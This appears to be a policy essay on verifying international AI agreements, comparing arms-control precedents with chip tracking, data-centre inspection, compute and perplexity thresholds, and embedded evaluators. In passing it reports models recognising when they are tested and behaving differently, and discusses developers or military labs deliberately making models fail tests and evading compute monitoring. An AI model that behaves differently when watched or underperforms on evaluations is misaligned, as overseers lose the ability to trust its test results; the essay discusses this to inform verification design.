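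In November 2026 the United States proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines for autonomous weapons. This looks more like a substitute for a treaty than a step towards one, since Washington opposes such a treaty. Human control over nuclear decisions is a more promising subject for a binding rule. The United States and China have already agreed on the principle, and neither would have to give up a weapon to write it into a treaty. But both would probably reject intrusive checks on their command systems.

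Shaffer and Pollack also warn that conflict between powerful states can lead governments to bargain over a non-binding text as if it were binding. This has begun to happen with AI. Turkey made sure that the word "must" in the CCW's elements created no new duties, and the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI because of what it might lead to. Supporters who present every declaration as a first step towards a treaty may therefore lose signatures from states that would have accepted a declaration alone.

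Some soft commitments work without becoming law. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw or destroy thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. They signed no treaty, and most of the weapons left service. Both leaders had their own reasons for wanting the cuts, including the danger that the Soviet Union would lose control of its arsenal as it broke up. An AI commitment could work in the same way where each side fears its own accidents, for instance in nuclear early warning. It would be less reliable where a state gains by cheating, and the difficulty of checking compliance would matter more in those cases.

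Governments could settle on an agreement between a full treaty and a declaration, combining a few binding rules, such as a duty to report serious incidents, with voluntary guidance that experts revise as the technology changes. Blanchard and Goussac found in confidential interviews that states' views on autonomous weapons were more varied than the public debate suggests. The Council of Europe's convention leaves room for such an arrangement on civilian AI, because under its preamble, in the text published by the Council of the EU, further instruments may supplement it on specific issues.

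To protect the ozone layer, states first agreed on a general treaty and later added specific rules. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 was binding but vague. Two months later, scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and by 1987 governments had agreed on the precise limits of the Montreal Protocol. The discovery created urgency, but diplomats also had a forum and several years of preparatory work. Such opportunities can pass, as the failure of the Baruch Plan showed. In research that Hatz reviews, Zaidi and Dafoe find that leaders seriously considered proposals as radical as that plan only between 1944 and 1951. A serious AI accident could create a similar opportunity, and governments would be better able to use it if they already had draft rules on incident reporting or pre-release testing.

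## Whether commitments on AI can be verified

A government that gives up a military advantage wants to know that its rivals have done the same. In 1988, Paul Nitze, an American arms control negotiator, described effective verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the cheater its benefit. By this standard, inspectors can miss small violations but must catch large ones in time. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, aims to detect within about a month the disappearance of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, which it treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

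Inspectors also have to verify compliance without learning secrets they do not need. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missile but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz recount that experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Secrets are harder to protect when the technology is complex. A study by Ding, which Hatz reviews, finds that rival states need a high degree of trust to cooperate on the more complex nuclear safety technologies, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

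No government has yet proposed an AI equivalent of 8 kilograms and one month.

### Lessons from chemical and biological weapons

Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention declares its stocks, its former weapons factories and many of its civilian chemical plants, and OPCW inspectors check the declarations on site. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though none has done so. Hosts may cover equipment or restrict access to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. By July 2023 the OPCW had confirmed that all declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes, had been destroyed.

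Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention has been weakest for undeclared weapons. Syria joined the convention in 2013, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. In 2018, a year after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, attackers in England used a Soviet-designed nerve agent that Russia had never declared.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how much a state can hide when a treaty has no inspections. The Soviet Union helped to bring the treaty into force in 1975 while running a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. An anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The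 United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, arguing that inspectors would be unlikely to catch cheaters and could expose the secrets of its drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

The difference is partly physical, since an army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, while a small culture of bacteria can multiply in the same tanks that make vaccines. Training a large AI model resembles making chemical weapons because it requires a big industrial site. Once trained, the model is more like a biological agent because anyone who has the file can copy it.

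### Training runs, deployed models and autonomous weapons

A large training run is the easiest of these activities to verify. It takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and a few companies make nearly all of those chips.

Commitments about models already in use are harder to verify. An inspector can put questions to a public chatbot, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that this would not uncover a secret model that a state uses for cyberattacks or disinformation. A dishonest developer might also recognise the inspector's questions and use a safer version of the model to answer them.

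An AI model may detect that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they are being assessed. To the researchers' surprise, these models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in use, so the results still helped to rank them. But an inspector could not assume that a model would misbehave as often in use as it did in a test.

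Limits on a weapon's autonomy are the hardest commitments to verify. A drone might show its operator a target and wait for approval before it fires, but a short software update could remove that step without changing the airframe, sensors or radio. Inspectors who read the code could not know whether the army changed it after they left. Few armies would let them read it anyway, because it could reveal how to deceive or jam the weapon.

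Some evidence might emerge in battle. A drone that keeps choosing targets after the enemy has jammed its radio link is probably autonomous, and engineers can examine drones that crash. But this evidence of a violation comes only after the weapon is in use. It is also of little use for judging drones whose links still work, since an attack looks the same to its victims whether or not a person approved it. Secure records of each approval would help, but the state that owns the weapon would hold them, as the Pentagon holds Maven's records on the Minab strike.

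A treaty on autonomous weapons might therefore have to rely on each army's own controls and on investigations after suspicious attacks. Monitoring computing power is not an alternative. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and they note that narrow military systems may need far less computing power.

### Six layers of verification

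Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, start from declarations, as the chemical treaty does. A state or company would report in confidence which large clusters of AI chips it owns and how it uses them. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

- The developer really did the work it reported.
- That work complied with the rules, for example because the model passed the required safety tests.
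- The reported clusters did no other large job in secret.
- No large cluster is missing from the report.

A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check. If three of the checks each have a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation but the search for hidden clusters has only a 30 per cent chance, the state will build a hidden cluster, and the system as a whole will have a 30 per cent chance of detecting it. Extra methods can raise that figure. Six independent methods, each with a 30 per cent chance of finding the cluster, would together find it about 88 per cent of the time.

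For this reason, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent "layers". One relies on security features inside the chips, two on devices attached to the chips, and the other three on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts more weight on tracking chips and sending inspectors to data centres. The table combines the two sets of proposals.

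| Mechanism | What it could detect | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Chips on their way to undeclared sites | Counting and cameras could start now; chips that report their own location need better security | Smuggling, and stolen keys that let a chip fake its location |
| Data-centre inspection | Missing or extra chips at a declared site | Could start now if the host agrees | Shows where the chips are, not what they compute |
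| On-chip records | Which model, code and data a chip used | Basic features exist, but skilled attackers can probably defeat them | Buyers may distrust the maker, and secure versions may require new chips |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips that does not fit the declared work | Engineers still have to develop the devices and the analysis | A tap could hide tools for spying or sabotage |
| Power and other sensors, with partial re-running of the work | Large undeclared jobs and false training records | Needs research and a computing site that both sides trust | Small jobs disappear in the margin of error |
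| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | In use already | A state may be unable to share its evidence |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Has precedents and needs little preparation | People can lie |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that employees know about | Has precedents and needs little preparation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |

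The sensors would work rather like an audit. A developer would report which model it trained and on what data, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the training on their own chips to see whether they got about the same result. They would then compare the data centre's electricity use with what the reported work should have needed. A large gap would suggest a second, secret job. The developer's model and data would have to enter the inspectors' computers, so the developer's own guards would watch what left the building.

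Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler method for sites meant only to run finished models. During training, chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a model that answers questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could divide a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips and severely limit the connections between groups. The site could still serve users but could not train a large model efficiently. Inspectors would need access to the building but would not have to look at the code.

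Features inside the chips could provide the most detailed evidence. Some chips can already run a test that two parties have agreed on without showing either party the other's secrets, and Britain's AI Security Institute tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. But such features have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in security technologies of this kind from Intel and AMD. Makers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

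Verification methods that rely on people are the closest to being ready for use, and Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblowers and interviews likely to be effective. But the Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for years, even though the programme had a huge staff, many of whom did not know its real purpose. A secret training run might need only a few hundred people, whom a state could watch closely.

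Both reports conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that most of the technical methods need years of research first. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology, so an agreement could start sooner if governments wanted it badly enough. That is plausible, but rivals would have to grant the most access at the start, when they trust each other least. The trend in nuclear arms control is not encouraging either. New START, the last treaty that allowed American and Russian officers to inspect each other's nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

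### One large training run

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that laws in California and New York already use to identify frontier models. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, but a well-run training job achieves around 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14. A run at that threshold would take 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

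A state could finish in 90 days with some 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 45 megawatts, enough for more than 30,000 American homes. Satellites could see the building, and the power company would know about the demand. If the state took a year instead, it could use 7,900 chips and draw only 11 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data centre.

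It could also divide the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large run over long-distance connections. Seven such sites, each drawing about 7 megawatts, could complete the 90-day run. Scher and Thiergart therefore favor tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings.

Time matters as much as size. An inspector who visited once a year could miss the 90-day run. If the inspector arrived a week after it ended, the finished model might already be stored elsewhere. Inspectors can hope to recover stolen plutonium, but they can never be sure of finding every copy of a file. To detect a run "in time to respond", inspectors would therefore have to detect it while it was under way, which would require continuous monitoring or visits every few weeks.

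Verification gets harder every year because better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with less computing power. The next table assumes that the computing power needed falls by a factor of three each year and that the chips stay the same.

| Years after the treaty | Operations for the same ability | Chips for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
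| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 | 15 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 5 megawatts |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 1.7 megawatts |

After three years, a training run that once needed the output of a small power station would fit in part of an ordinary data centre. According to the forum discussion *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, the factor of three may be too low for developers catching up with an ability others have already reached, though some of the much higher estimates are too high. Newer chips would reduce the numbers further.

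Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and concluded that caps on computing power are not enough by themselves to hold back improvements in algorithms.

The threshold is already out of date. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The treaty in this example would have allowed all of them. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic has been asking lawmakers since June to lower the legal threshold to 10^25. At that level a 90-day training run takes about 3,200 chips, near the bottom of the range that Baker and colleagues think inspectors could monitor.

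States could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to inspect more and smaller sites, many of them used for harmless work. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a particular ability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to watch the newest models, so that governments can understand a dangerous ability and prepare defences before it spreads.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

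OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, perplexity, on 22 November 2026. AI developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen, and a lower figure is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, for the company's models. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.76 for the model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose from about 37 to 47 per cent.

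Pachocki expects further powerful abilities to emerge between 0.68 and 0.70, though nobody knows which ones. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring their models. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman endorsed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that the company makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Governments face the same problem in arms control.

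A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on operations. Perplexity falls when algorithms improve, so a developer that builds a better model with fewer chips would still reach the limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a similar point from a personal comment by an employee of METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models.

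But outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because the company calculated them on its own internal computer code, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out. Pachocki admits that results are hard to compare between companies that use different data. Reuters, cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), noted that the proposal does not specify the milestone or who would verify it.

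Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index that combines many tests of ability.

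| OpenAI model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. This is strong evidence against relying on loss alone, and Pachocki had conceded the general point.

Kaplan also objects that companies could react by making their loss look worse than it is, for instance by changing the last part of pretraining. This would do them little harm, because customers do not buy a model for its loss. Companies might also use smaller pretrained models and much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks that could be more dangerous, since a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. In Anthropic's automated tests, the much larger Fable 5.2 misbehaved less than the small Haiku 5.5, scoring 2.67 against 3.19.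 But Fable was also the best at recognising when it was being tested, so Kaplan treats this evidence as preliminary.

He would combine loss with a score for the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also thinks that progress in monitoring and the share of AI research done by AI deserve at least as much attention as performance.

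A combination of measures describes the risk better, but states would find it harder to verify. Inspectors can estimate computing power from chips and electricity without seeing the model. To measure loss or ability, they need the model itself and must know that it is the right one. Kaplan's argument about customers applies mainly to companies. A company that made its product look weak would lose sales, but a military laboratory would lose nothing by making its model fail a test. A treaty might therefore use computing power to decide which sites to watch, and tests of the models there to decide what their owners may do next.

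### Evaluators inside companies

Companies have started to let outside evaluators work among their staff, the closest thing frontier AI has to resident inspectors. These evaluators could help check whether companies keep voluntary promises. In late November 2026, for example, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. An evaluator with access to the company's records could confirm both dates.

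METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave them internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let them interview employees. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the METR staff concluded that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders could not have reached that conclusion from public models alone.

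Anthropic could not change METR's overall conclusions on risk, but it could remove confidential information from the report. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. In an account reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

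Arms control inspectors work under similar restrictions. For 13 years from 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. They could check what left the plants but could not move freely through the workshops. Neither government published everything its inspectors saw. Confidential evidence is acceptable if the party that needs reassurance trusts the people who have seen it.

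The inspectors in Votkinsk worked for the rival government and had a treaty right to be there, whereas METR is an American organisation that enters an American company by invitation. China would have little reason to trust its findings, and the United States would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials into Anthropic. Evaluators in a company also see only what that company does, so they could not find a secret government project. No army has invited them to examine its targeting software.

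Embedded evaluators are therefore a better model for national regulation than for a treaty between rivals. They could still help prepare for such a treaty by showing which records reveal a violation and how to protect trade secrets. A joint agency might later use their methods. Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency in 1991 in which inspectors from each country visit the other's nuclear facilities. But those two countries had already decided to end their nuclear rivalry, while the United States and China have not decided to end their rivalry in AI.

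### What the new forums' texts provide

A treaty verified by inspection, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, combines declarations, inspections and a body that judges compliance. The table shows whether the main recent texts on AI include these elements.

| Text | Declarations | Inspection | Compliance body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, from Bletchley to New Delhi | None required | None | None |
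| Companies' Seoul commitments | Each company publishes its own safety framework | No right of access | None |
| Paris Call | Non-sensitive test results in a shared repository | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" | None |
| REAIM's A Coruña text | Voluntary sharing of national policies | States may explore visits "where feasible" | None |
| US Political Declaration | No duty to list systems | A state's own personnel audit its methods | None |
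| CCW experts' elements | No duty to list weapons | None | None |
| US–China understandings | Planned notices of incidents | None | None |
| Council of Europe convention, not in force | Reports by the parties | None | Conference of the parties, without inspectors |

None of the texts gives one state the right to inspect another's AI systems. The Council of Europe's convention comes closest to having a compliance body, but it does not cover national defence. The Paris Call has the most relevant plans for civilian models, though it lets companies decide how much outsiders may see.

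Most of the texts do not limit anything, so the lack of verification is less of a failure than it may seem. Inspectors could not verify a promise to use "appropriate" human involvement, however much access they had. States would first have to agree on something that an outsider can measure, such as the size of a training run or a test that every model must pass before release. For autonomous weapons, states could agree on a precise rule and still have no good way to check compliance.

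### Transparency without verification

Confidence-building measures can reduce some dangers without inspections. In 1988, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before test launches of long-range missiles. Each side had little reason to lie, because it wanted the other to know that a test was not an attack, and because the other side's satellites would detect the launch anyway.

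A state could warn another about an escaped AI agent, explain which nuclear warning tasks it will not give to AI, or describe how its lawyers review new weapons. Such disclosures are most believable when both sides benefit from the truth. They are much less useful when a state gains from concealment, as it would if it were secretly building a model for cyberattacks.

Unverified reports can also mislead. Since 1987 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly reports on laboratories and outbreaks, though in many years fewer than half of them have sent one. The Soviet Union took part while it continued its weapons programme. A government that relaxed its defences because of the Soviet reports would have been less safe than one that had received none.

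Still, if one side volunteers information, others may follow. Anthropic published its loss figures twelve days after OpenAI did, although both companies had long kept such numbers secret. Governments could begin similarly by declaring their largest data centres. Nobody could be sure at first that the lists were complete, but intelligence agencies could check them against satellite images and chip sales. Any later inspections could start from these lists, and a state that had left out a site would have to explain why.
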